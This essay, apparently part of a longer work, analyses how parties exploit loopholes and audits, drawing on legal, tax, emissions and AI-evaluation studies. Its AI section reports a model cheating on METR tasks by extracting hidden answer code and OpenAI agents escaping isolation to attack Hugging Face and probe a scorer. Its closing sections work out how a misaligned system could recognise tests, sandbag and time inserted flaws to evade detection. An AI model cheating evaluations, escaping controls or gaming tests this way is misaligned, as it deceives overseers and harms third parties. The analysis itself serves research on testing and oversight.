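Repeating the tests on each new model shows how it chooses among the moves a tester has provided. Payne's simulated leaders picked from 30 listed actions, and the agents buying toner picked from a list of suppliers. Outside such experiments players have no such list, so the defence of standard theory depends on whether a careful analyst can, with enough effort, write a complete one. If so, the analyst can solve the game with the ordinary tools. But if capable players keep finding moves that careful people left out, a rule-writer also needs ways to cope with unknown moves, such as paying by results.

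Some surprises don't require a new move. The rules of chess define every legal move, yet players still discover new openings. Similarly, a firm that stays just below the size at which a law applies is using a threshold set by the law itself. In both cases the strategy was already in the game, but the analyst hadn't worked out where it led. A chess player who gets advice through a hidden earpiece, however, is doing something that isn't a move on the board. More computing power helps an analyst find the new opening, but it doesn't help with the earpiece unless somebody thinks of adding it to the game.

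### Flaws in laws already in force

Since 1901, Australia's constitution has barred citizens of other countries from sitting in parliament. In 2017, people realised that the deputy prime minister, among others, held a second citizenship under foreign law. He had to leave office, the government's majority was in danger, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, use this case to introduce a term borrowed from computer security, where a zero-day is a software flaw that its maker doesn't yet know about. A legal zero-day has to meet five conditions:

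- It is a new discovery about how a law works or how several laws interact.
- It takes effect immediately, without a court case or an official's decision.
- It comes from outside the legal system, which excludes disruptive new legislation.
- It seriously disrupts government or some other function of society.
- It takes weeks or months to repair.

All the laws behind the Australian crisis were public, so a diligent lawyer could in principle have predicted it. But a list of consequences written in 1901 would not have stayed complete, because other countries can change their citizenship laws without consulting Australia. Nobody planned the crisis as an attack, so it is better evidence that laws have hidden consequences than that adversaries will find them.

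Sadler and Sherburn tested whether AI models could find such flaws. Volunteer lawyers each took a real statute they knew well, picked a clause that much of it depended on, and made a small change that looked reasonable but stopped the law from working. In one case, slightly narrower definitions legalized conduct that the statute was supposed to prohibit. Each puzzle took three to ten hours to write. The models received the original and altered texts, shortened to fit their input limits, and had to identify the serious problem and explain why it mattered.

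The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 10% of the time. OpenAI's o3 scored 6.7%, and the other four scored between 1.9% and 5.2%. All six margins of error extend to zero, so the test can't reliably rank the models, although Sadler and Sherburn claim that it does. Each puzzle had only one accepted answer, so a model could find a different, genuine flaw and get no credit. Sadler and Sherburn expected human experts to do much better but reported no human scores.

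The models date from spring 2025, so their low scores are little reassurance about later models. The test also measures how well a model finds planted flaws, but a rule-writer has to worry about flaws nobody knows about, which may be harder to find or more numerous.

### Searching formal rules for loopholes

If a legal surprise comes from an overlooked combination of rules, a computer might find it by trying many combinations. *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) describes a prototype that does this for a multinational company, using a small set of corporate and tax laws translated into formal rules. The program starts with an American company that owns a patent. The company can create subsidiaries, license the patent within the group or transfer its ownership. The program tries many sequences of these steps and calculates the profit after tax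 for each.

Fratrič and colleagues then compared the plans that did business in all four of the model's markets (the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland). These plans are economically equivalent, so without loopholes they should leave the company with roughly the same profit, but profits fell in sharp steps from one group of plans to the next. The most profitable group relied unusually often on two provisions of Dutch tax law that concern low-tax jurisdictions such as Bermuda. When the researchers examined the corporate structures, they found an Irish company, managed from Bermuda, that licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the rest of the group. This is the core of the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", which companies used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

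The program showed that a search can assemble a loophole from ordinary steps. But its designers already knew the scheme and had chosen the laws and countries to illustrate it, so the result doesn't show that the program would find an unknown scheme. Counting how often each law appeared revealed the Dutch part of the scheme but not the Irish part. The biggest obstacle was turning legal text into formal rules, which even the larger language models did not do reliably enough.

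*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates lawsuits in which a plaintiff and a defendant respond to each other by choosing from 13 actions, such as requesting documents, filing a motion or offering to settle. A simulated judge grants motions and imposes sanctions with preset probabilities. Each side also has an exploitation score, which rises when that side drives up the opponent's costs and workload or pushes for a settlement with a weak case, and falls when that side incurs sanctions.

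In one harmful sequence, a player repeatedly requested moderate numbers of documents and offered to settle between requests. Each request was valid and too small to attract a sanction, but together they became expensive for the opponent.

Badhe compared four ways of choosing actions. The first followed hand-written rules, and the second used the language model GPT-4o to choose each action. The third learned which general tactic worked best, then used GPT-4o to produce an action that fit the tactic. The fourth, PPO, used reinforcement learning and trained for 300 lawsuits against an opponent that followed the hand-written rules.

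| | Win rate (a settlement counts as half a win) | Exploitation score as plaintiff | Rating from matches among all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 74% | 1.3 | −97.6 |
| Learned tactic plus GPT-4o | 57% | 1.1 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o alone | 43% | 15.8 | 95.9 |
| Hand-written rules | 25% | 40.0 | −97.9 |

The win rates and the ratings rank the players differently. PPO won most often, yet its rating is almost the same as the weakest player's. In the pairwise comparisons, it had an advantage only over the hand-written rules, which it had trained against. Badhe explains that the ratings favour players who keep most matches close, but this hardly accounts for so large a gap.

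The exploitation scores also fit poorly with the claim that learning agents discover harmful tactics. The hand-written rules, which did no learning, had by far the highest score. The two methods that learned scored only slightly above 1, though most of their lawsuits still exceeded 0.6, Badhe's threshold for exploitation. The average score was 24.6 with the judge least inclined to impose sanctions and 25.7 with the judge most inclined to, although Badhe writes that stricter sanctions reliably reduced exploitation.

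LegalSim uses no data from real courts, and its judge never adapts to the players' tactics. Every action in its harmful sequences is on Badhe's list. An orthodox theorist can fairly say that both these sequences and the tax scheme are strategies in a fully described game, and that an analyst could have found them with enough calculation.

### When an AI model leaves the intended test

Tests of AI models provide better evidence about moves missing from the list. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered many such moves in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time.

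Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which it cheated.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
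|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. By that rule, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Counting cheating as success makes the estimate for Sol more than 20 times as high.

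Suppose a model attempts a hard task ten times. It solves the task properly twice, fails three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the tester leaves out the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

The 20% is a fair measure of how often the model did what the tester wanted. It may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task properly in some of the runs where it cheated. The 40% leaves out those runs, so it is correct only if the model would have done as well in them as in the rest, which is unlikely if it tends to cheat when it gets stuck. For Sol, leaving out the cheating also removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. The 70% measures how often the model can get a passing mark by any means. Some of that success would disappear in a test without the same bugs, but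 the model's ability to find them matters to anyone worried about break-ins.

No scoring rule can recover what the model would have done if it had stayed within the intended game. A tester could report all three outcomes separately, or fix the bugs and rerun the test. Even the 11.3 hours may be too high, since any cheating that METR failed to detect counted as success. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied when it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

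METR also warned that it might become more concerned if future models visibly misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. An inspector who finds no violations has the same problem, since violations may have been hidden. Sol is not the only model that cheats. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks.

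In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 supposedly separate agents had been in contact and that about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the effort did not improve their scores, and most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

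OpenAI had isolated the agents, so it must have considered that they might try to get out, but it didn't know which routes they would find. This resembles Halpern and Rêgo's virtual move, which a player suspects but can't describe, more than complete unawareness. The stuck agents also had little chance of succeeding within the intended game. When nobody can meet a target by permitted means, the rule-writer should expect agents to search more for other means.

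### Letting the rule-writer search first

An orthodox theorist can reply that the rule-writer can run any search the regulated party can, and do so before the rule takes effect. Researchers have designed their tools for this purpose. Sadler and Sherburn asked their models to review bills for Australia's parliamentary drafting office, Fratrič and colleagues want governments to check new tax laws this way, and Badhe recommends testing legal procedures in simulation before courts adopt them.

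This works best if both sides overlook the same things. Suppose a rule has 20 loopholes and a search finds each with a probability of 90%. The rule-writer searches first and closes every loophole it finds, which leaves two on average. If the regulated party's search misses exactly the same ones, it finds nothing. But if its search succeeds or fails independently, each loophole has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 of escaping the rule-writer and being found by the party. The probability that the party finds at least one is then

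1 − (1 − 0.09)²⁰ ≈ 0.85.

The party may also search years later, with a better program than the rule-writer had.

None of these studies measured how long it takes both to find and to close loopholes in the same set of rules, so the evidence on which is faster comes from scattered cases. The Australian flaw went unnoticed for more than a century and then took about 18 months to repair. The Double Irish scheme lasted about 20 years despite becoming notorious, so knowing about a loophole is not always enough to get it closed.

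OpenAI's experience suggests that a capable searcher can respond to a repair within days. The company began closing known gaps on 5 July, and its agents had found new ones by 8 July. Poor communication made the repair less effective. One team had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the people who led the July response did not realise how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed warnings. A better-organised defender might have done better with the same tools.

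Closing a loophole can also catch innocent conduct. Fratrič and colleagues had a second program learn a rule to separate tax avoidance from other plans. The rule classified 98% of plans correctly, but that figure overstates its performance because avoidance was rare. About one in six of the plans it flagged were not avoidance, and it seems to have missed about a third of the plans that were. (The paper reports that the rule detected 99.4% of avoidance plans and correctly left alone 67% of the others, but its remaining figures make sense only if these two labels are swapped.) Fratrič and colleagues advise lawmakers to target only the most serious cases and tolerate some minor avoidance.

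AI models may eventually help rule-writers as much as they help those looking for loopholes, but early evidence is discouraging. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities they study are becoming harder to measure. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article also notes that reinforcement learning has brought the largest gains where a computer can check the answer. A computer can often check whether a particular loophole works, but outside small formal systems it can't confirm that none remain. Training may therefore make models better at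 finding loopholes faster than it makes them better at writing rules without them, though METR's task was to invent whole tests, not to repair flaws in existing ones.

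## Whether publishing a rule helps the rule-writer

Commitment theory implies that a rule-writer should publish the details of a rule, because the inspector in the inspection game does better by announcing a checking rate and sticking to it. A rule-writer may still want to keep the details secret if most rules contain loopholes and software is getting better at finding them.

But a party that knows exactly what a rule requires also knows the least it can do to comply. It can stop just inside the legal line or, like some of the AI agents that bought toner, treat a small fine as the price of breaking the rule. Whether publishing helps the rule-writer depends partly on whether it publishes the legal line, the frequency of checks, or the particular days and files the inspector has chosen.

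### Gaming a published pass mark

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules that people try to satisfy by changing how they look to the decision-maker. Moritz Hardt and co-authors published the standard model in 2016. As Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, restate it, the game has two steps:

1. The decision-maker publishes a rule *f*, which gives a score to every possible set of features. Features are what the decision-maker can observe about a person, such as income or test results.
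2. A person with features *x* changes them to the features *z* that maximise *f*(*z*) − *c*(*x*, *z*), where *c*(*x*, *z*) is the cost of changing *x* into *z*.

The decision-maker knows these costs and which original features make a person qualified. It chooses the rule that will make the fewest mistakes after people have changed their features. This is a Stackelberg game with the decision-maker as leader.

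*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the effect. Applicants' true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and an applicant is qualified at 1.9 or above. An applicant gains 1 by passing and loses an amount equal to any increase in their apparent score. If the decision-maker publishes a pass mark of 1.9, everyone with a true score from 0.9 up to 1.9 will raise their apparent score to reach it. Half of all applicants then pass without being qualified.

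The decision-maker could raise the pass mark to 2.9. Anyone with a true score below 1.9 would have to pay more than 1 to reach it, which is more than a pass is worth, so only qualified applicants would pass. But they would have to pay between 0.9 and 1, even though they were already qualified. If the test only goes up to 2, the best pass mark is 2. Applicants with true scores between 1 and 1.9 still pass, so the rule is right for only 55% of applicants.

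Some of the effort people put into meeting a rule makes them better qualified, but the basic model treats all of it as gaming. In Xie and colleagues' hiring example, more education improves an applicant's qualifications, while overstating years of coding experience doesn't. Publishing a rule is less risky when the easiest way to meet it is to do what the rule-writer wants.

### Revealing part of the rule

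Now suppose the pass mark is 2, but applicants think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. Going from 1.8 to 2 takes 0.2 units of effort and raises an applicant's perceived chance of passing by only 0.1, so unqualified applicants stop short of 2 and fail. Applicants with a true score of 1.9 or more need at most 0.1 units of effort to reach 2, so they do, and the rule classifies every applicant correctly.

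Cohen and colleagues present this as a case for partial disclosure, in which the decision-maker truthfully announces that the pass mark is either 1.8 or 2. But the applicants already believed this, so saying nothing would work just as well.

Partial disclosure does better than silence if the applicants start with less accurate beliefs. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the pass mark is 1, a 45% chance that it is 1.8 and a 5% chance that it is 2. Reaching 2 now seems to add only 0.05 to the chance of passing, so qualified applicants with scores between 1.9 and 1.95 don't try to reach it, and they fail. If the decision-maker announces that the pass mark is not 1, the applicants' beliefs go back to 90% for 1.8 and 10% for 2, and all qualified applicants pass again.

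The method works here because applicants are 90% sure of the wrong pass mark. Some spend as much as 0.9 to reach 1.8 and get nothing, and they will probably warn the next group. Cohen and colleagues assume that beliefs come from past use of the same rule, but such a large error should be unlikely to last once people have experience of that rule. They also prove that deciding how much to reveal is computationally hard when applicants can hold any beliefs, but easy in some simple cases.

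### Hiding the rule

Decision-makers sometimes hide a rule completely and change it over time. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies applicants who see only past rules and respond to a weighted average of them. Each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it, where γ is between 0 and 1.

Secrecy can multiply the largest number of mistakes the decision-maker might make by roughly 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. In other cases, it multiplies this number by roughly *k*, the largest number of different starting points that people can make look the same.

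Secrecy can hurt the decision-maker partly because it makes applicants' true features harder to infer. When the rule is public, people who can't meet it have no reason to change anything, so a rejected application shows their true features. When it is secret, people have to guess, and they may change their features and still be rejected. The decision-maker then can't tell which of the *k* starting points they came from. These are worst-case results for decision-makers who don't randomise, so they don't show that secrecy usually hurts.

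Secrecy also gives little protection if people can guess the rule. Xie and colleagues simulated applicants who took advice from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, with 1,000 applicants in each of five settings, including hiring and lending. The models did not see the decision rule, but in most settings their advice raised scores by about as much on average as a response calculated from the real rule. Most of the features were familiar, such as education, income and debt, and an unusual rule might be harder to guess.

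### When people's ability to game the rule is unknown

To raise a pass mark by the right amount, a rule-writer must know how far people can raise their scores. Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023), in *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, assume the rule-writer doesn't know this limit and let it vary from person to person. The rule-writer has a list of candidate rules, one of which would make no mistakes, and must find that rule by trial and error.

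Without gaming, the decision-maker can find the right rule among 1,024 candidates with at most ten mistakes, because it can arrange for each mistake to eliminate half the remaining candidates. It can still do this with gaming if it sees each person's original features before choosing a rule. It ranks the remaining rules by how far the person would have to move to pass, and applies the middle one. If a qualified person fails, the decision-maker can discard that rule and all the more demanding ones. If an unqualified person passes, it can discard that rule and all the less demanding ones.

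If the decision-maker sees the original features only afterwards, it may make as many as 1,023 mistakes. If people can change their features in ways other than moving a limited distance, it may make a similar number even when it sees the originals first. A teacher who knows the students' classwork before setting a take-home exam is therefore in a much better position than one who sees it later. A rule-writer may gain more by learning about the people it regulates in advance than by hiding the rule from them.

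### Publishing the rate but not the dates

According to commitment theory, the inspector should publish how often it checks, which is different from publishing the dates. Suppose the inspector checks one day in four. If it decides at random each morning, violating is worth 10 − 50 × 0.25 = −2.5 to the other party, so that party complies and the inspector loses 0.5 per day. If the inspector announces that it will come every fourth day, the party complies on that day and violates on the other three. The inspector then loses (2 + 3 × 20)/4 = 15.5 per day for the same number of checks.

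For example, some air quality monitors under the US Clean Air Act run on a fixed schedule of one day in six. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from areas with these monitors and found that air quality was significantly worse on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. The monitored days fall equally often on every day of the week, so weekly patterns of traffic and work can't explain the difference.

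Zou traces the difference to short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and the city risked breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the counties with the largest gaps tended to have wood product manufacturing and mining.

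A secret schedule is not enough if the regulated party controls the monitor. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitor shutdowns coincided with local governments' own pollution alerts, which would suggest that the governments skipped monitoring when they expected bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. They suggest satellite measurements as one possible deterrent.

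*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates similar behaviour by a firm that reports a compliance figure twice a year for six years. On audited dates, the auditor compares the report with the true figure. One version of the firm overstates the figure by 0.05, except on dates when it expects an audit. When the firm knew the dates, the auditor never caught it under any of the five audit policies tested. Under one of these policies, the auditor chose the dates at random but then told the firm what they were.

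When those random dates stayed secret, the auditor faced two simple strategies. One firm always overstated its figure, and another guessed the audit dates. The auditor caught each firm in all 30 runs, usually within the first few reports.

Secret dates don't help if the firm can weaken the evidence. The auditor allows for chance by flagging a report only if its error is larger than

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

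where *p* is the reported figure and *n* is the number of cases behind it. At *p* = 0.5, this margin is 0.031 for 1,000 cases and 0.098 for 100 cases. A firm that cuts its sample to 100 can therefore overstate its figure by 0.05 in every report without being flagged, even if the auditor checks them all. Requiring at least 500 cases catches this at the first audit, but it also flags honest firms that have only a few cases.

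Another policy audits every report after the first suspicious gap. Against a firm that always overstates its figure, this leaves half as much misreporting unaudited as auditing every third report does. But a firm that is honest on the known audit dates never triggers the extra audits. The benchmark has no payoffs, and its simulated firms don't learn, so it can show which audit policies fail against a given trick but not which tricks real firms would choose.

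### Changing the auditor's incentives

A dishonest auditor can also use a published standard to decide what number to report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment on environmental audits of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. When plants chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although the true emissions were typically higher.

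For some of the plants, the experiment changed the audit market to give auditors a reason to report accurately. These auditors falsely reported a much smaller share of plants as meeting the standard, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

This fits Tsebelis's argument that reducing violations requires changing the monitor's payoffs. The experiment shows that plants can respond to a better audit by polluting less, not just by finding new ways to hide their pollution. It did not test whether hiding the standard would have helped.

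### Rules that a computer can read

Some governments and researchers want to publish legal rules as computer code as well as text, so that firms can check automatically whether they comply. The same code could help firms find how far they can go without breaking a rule.

In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) simulates this with 80 firms that choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to breaking it openly. The firms learn from their past rewards and copy profitable competitors. The main outcome is the share of firms whose conduct falls in a narrow band just inside the legal line. He compares four designs for machine-readable rules with a vague rule that never changes. The table gives averages over 30 runs. "Apparent share" is the share that the regulator measures as being in the band.

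| | Share just inside the line | Apparent share | Consumer harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed rule | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.175 |
| Machine-readable, fixed rule | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.202 |
| Machine-readable, regularly updated | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.194 |
| Machine-readable, updated by a learning regulator | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.183 |
| Machine-readable, with anti-gaming design | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.177 |

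Making the rule machine-readable moved more firms to the edge, but a regulator who saw only the measurements would have seen an increase almost three times as large as the real one, because clearer rules also made the measurements more precise. Open violations also rose, from 22% to 27%. Regularly updating the rule reduced harm slightly but had no reliable effect on how many firms stayed near the edge.

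In the anti-gaming design, the regulator varies its audits at random but keeps their expected number the same. Signs of actual harm trigger a review even if a firm seems to meet the rule.

In a separate set of runs, Xufeng He removed one part at a time. Harm rose from 0.177 to 0.197 without the harm-based reviews, but only to 0.179 without the random variation. Increasing audits by a third instead of using either part left harm at 0.196. The reviews therefore accounted for nearly all of the reduction in harm. Like Carroll's contracts, they respond to results and work less well if firms can hide those results.

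About 80% of firms still used edge strategies under the anti-gaming design, and the share using loopholes rose from 11.4% to 12.6%. Harm was no lower than under the vague rule with no safeguards. The simulation leaves out courts and legal advice, and clear rules have other benefits, so these results don't show that vague rules are better in practice.

The increase in edge behaviour also depends heavily on the assumptions. Xufeng He assumes that firms adjust faster and copy one another more when rules are machine-readable. The share near the edge was 0.376 with more precise measurement alone and 0.413 with all the assumed effects. Widening the band from 0.045 to 0.08 shrank the difference between vague and machine-readable rules from 0.045 to 0.012 and removed the anti-gaming design's effect on the share near the edge.

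Running the simulation more times would make these averages more precise but would not make the assumptions more realistic. The results show that clearer rules could lead firms to move closer to the line, but not how many real firms would do so.

### Mixing two banned behaviours

Some rules are open to gaming even if nobody can exploit their exact limits. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a proposed licensing scheme for AI providers. The regulator can test a provider's system but can't look inside it. The provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a public list. Each licence sets how much the provider may earn, up to a cap, based on the test results.

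The regulator wants compliant providers to expect more than the fee and all others to expect no more than the fee. Providers who know how good their systems are will then sort themselves. Singh and colleagues prove that such a list exists if and only if the set of banned behaviours is closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (any random mixture of banned behaviours is also banned). Mathematicians call a closed, convex set of probability distributions a credal set.

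Suppose, for example, that the regulator bans coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time, but allows a fair coin. A provider who has only the two banned coins can pick one at random before every toss and get heads half the time. In 100 tosses, one banned coin alone would give about 20 heads and the other about 80, but the provider gets about 50. A regulator who tests the record against each banned coin separately will conclude that the provider is using neither.

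The regulator can't solve this with a more careful test. A record from the mixed coins looks exactly like one from a fair coin, so the regulator has to admit both or ban both.

The mathematics is easiest to see with a licence that depends on a single toss and pays *a* for heads and *b* for tails. Suppose the fee is 10. To keep out both banned coins, the licence must satisfy

0.2*a* + 0.8*b* ≤ 10 and 0.8*a* + 0.2*b* ≤ 10.

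Adding these and dividing by two gives 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* ≤ 10, so a provider with a fair coin can't make a profit either. If the regulator instead bans every coin with a 20% to 80% chance of heads, the banned set is convex, and a licence can still reward a provider whose coin lands heads 90% of the time. With *a* = 12 and *b* = 2, for example, a provider with an 80% coin earns 10 on average, and one with a 90% coin earns 11.

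Singh and colleagues confirmed the problem in a simulation with three banned patterns of results. A provider that switched among them at random got a licence from a regulator that tested for each pattern separately. The provider could not profit when the regulator also banned all mixtures of the three.

Many real requirements have this problem, particularly checklists where a provider must pass every item to comply. Suppose a system must be more than 70% accurate for each of two groups of users. One model is 90% accurate for the first group and 60% for the second, and another has the opposite results. Both fail, but a provider that picks one of them at random for each user gets 75% accuracy for both groups and passes.

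Whether this is gaming depends on the purpose of the rule. If the purpose is to give both groups an accurate service on average, the mixture achieves it. If each model does something unacceptable whenever it is used, such as applying a discriminatory test, mixing them doesn't fix that. The theorem shows that a regulator can't distinguish a mixture from a single model with the same results, but it doesn't identify which mixtures are harmful.

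A regulator that wants to stop all such mixing can extend the ban to every mixture, but this would exclude some compliant providers. It can also choose a different measure, such as average accuracy across the two groups. That would avoid the mathematical problem, but both original models would then pass with 75%.

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues used the scheme to license software that identifies birds. One model relied on the photo's background, while the other had been trained to rely on it less. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the second model's licence reached the cap and the first model's never earned back its fee. This was an easy test, because the researchers built the banned set from a model of the first kind. The scheme also assumes that providers respond to expected profit and that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use.

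### Audit duties in AI law

European law requires repeated audits or monitoring of some AI systems and online platforms. According to Burnat and Davidson, the Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of very large platforms and reports on content moderation every six months. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

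These laws do not prescribe any of the audit policies in the benchmark. The minimum sample size and the escalating audits are Burnat and Davidson's own proposals. A regulator could publish the standard and how often audits occur, but keep secret which months or cases an auditor will recheck. It could also require a sample large enough to detect a 5-point error. Where firms choose and pay their own auditors, the Gujarat experiment suggests changing that arrangement too.

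This secrecy has legal limits. Xufeng He argues that regulators may use chance to decide whom to review, but not to create hidden legal requirements. In his view, signs of harm should normally lead to a review instead of automatic liability, and firms should receive notice and reasons and be able to contest the decision.

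## Testing a party that knows it may be tested

Keeping audit dates secret helps an auditor only if the firm can't tell when an audit is under way. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars could recognise an emissions test.

The first strong evidence came from Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. They drove three diesel cars along five routes in California with portable measuring instruments on board. One car emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed, and another emitted 5 to 20 times as much. Yet the same two cars emitted about half the limit or less on the official test cycle in a laboratory. Both were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car stayed within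 the limit on every type of route except hilly rural roads.

According to the EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, Volkswagen's software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, all of which closely matched the official procedure. It turned the emission controls fully on during a test and made them less effective in normal driving. Volkswagen admitted this in September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of affected cars at about 590,000, from model years 2009 to 2016. Those with smaller engines emitted up to 40 times the limit, and those with larger engines up to nine times.

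In the inspection game, the inspector examined a disguised violation directly and failed to detect it. The laboratory measured the Volkswagens' emissions correctly, but the results didn't apply to driving on the road.

Volkswagen's deception was deliberate, but similar behaviour can arise without anyone planning it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) mentions an experiment with evolving digital organisms. The experimenters wanted to avoid organisms that copied themselves quickly, so they measured copying rates during certain episodes. The organisms evolved to copy themselves quickly in all the other episodes.

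### A game between a tester and an AI system

Kovařík and colleagues use a simple game to examine what a company can learn from testing an AI system that writes software. The system is either aligned and tries to write secure code, or misaligned and prefers to insert security flaws once it is in real use. The company initially considers these equally likely. It runs 1,000 tests and releases the system for 10,000 real uses only if it finds no flaw. We assume for now that the tests reveal every flaw and that an aligned system never makes a mistake.

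Suppose first that a misaligned system inserts a flaw 1% of the time, whatever the circumstances. It passes all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. An aligned system always passes, so the odds that a passing system is misaligned are about 1 to 23,000.

Now suppose that the system acts strategically and always recognises a test. A misaligned system writes secure code in all 1,000 tests and then inserts a flaw in each of the 10,000 real uses. Aligned and misaligned systems both pass every test, so the company still thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is misaligned, however many tests it runs. Tests can still show that a system has a particular skill, but they can't show that it lacks one, because it may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

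In the third case, the tests look exactly like real use, and the system doesn't remember its tests once it is in use. Game theorists call such forgetting imperfect recall. The system can therefore only choose a single probability *p* of inserting a flaw, which applies to every input in both tests and real use. Suppose each flaw in real use is worth 1 to a misaligned system, and everything else is worth 0.

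1. The system passes all the tests with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰.
2. If it passes, it inserts 10,000*p* flaws on average.
3. Its expected payoff is therefore 10,000*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰.
4. A higher *p* means more flaws after release but a smaller chance of release. The payoff is highest where its derivative is zero, which requires (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1,000*p*(1 − *p*)⁹⁹⁹ = 0.
5. Dividing by (1 − *p*)⁹⁹⁹ gives 1 − *p* = 1,000*p*, so *p* = 1/1,001.

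The system therefore misbehaves on about one in 1,000 inputs. It passes with probability (1,000/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and then inserts about ten flaws. A system that has passed still has a 27% chance of being misaligned, far worse than 1 in 23,000 but better than 50%.

Running more tests reduces the harm without making a misaligned system easier to catch. With 2,000 tests, the system would halve its rate of misconduct. It would insert about five flaws after release and still pass 37% of the time.

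The result depends heavily on how much the system values behaving well. Under Kovařík and colleagues' general formula, a system that values a secure use more than about a thousandth as much as a flaw never misbehaves, because it would risk losing 10,000 secure uses. A system that dislikes writing secure code as much as it likes inserting flaws misbehaves about half the time and is almost certain to fail.

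### Occasional clues

Real tests are likely to fall between these extremes. Kovařík and colleagues therefore consider a system that sometimes finds proof that it is in a test or in real use, and otherwise learns nothing. A misaligned system complies when it has proof of a test and misbehaves when it has proof of real use. When it has no proof, its behavior depends on whether proof tends to appear in tests or in real use.

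Suppose 1% of real uses contain a clue that they are real, such as a news report too recent to appear in any test, and no test contains one. If the system complies whenever it sees no clue, it passes every test and still inserts about 100 flaws after release. Misbehaving without a clue would add more flaws but put the release at risk, and about 100 tests are enough to make the risk too great. The remaining 900 tests don't reduce the number of flaws any further, because the system would comply in all of them anyway.

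Clues that appear only in tests have the opposite effect. Suppose 90% of the tests contain a clue, such as an obviously invented company, and real uses never do. An input without a clue is then more likely to be real, so the system inserts flaws more often when it sees none. But one test in ten has no clue, and the system can fail there. In effect, the company has 100 useful tests instead of 1,000. The system passes 37% of the time and, when it does, goes on to insert about 100 flaws. Extra tests help in this case, since 10,000 tests of the same quality would bring the number of flaws back down to about ten.

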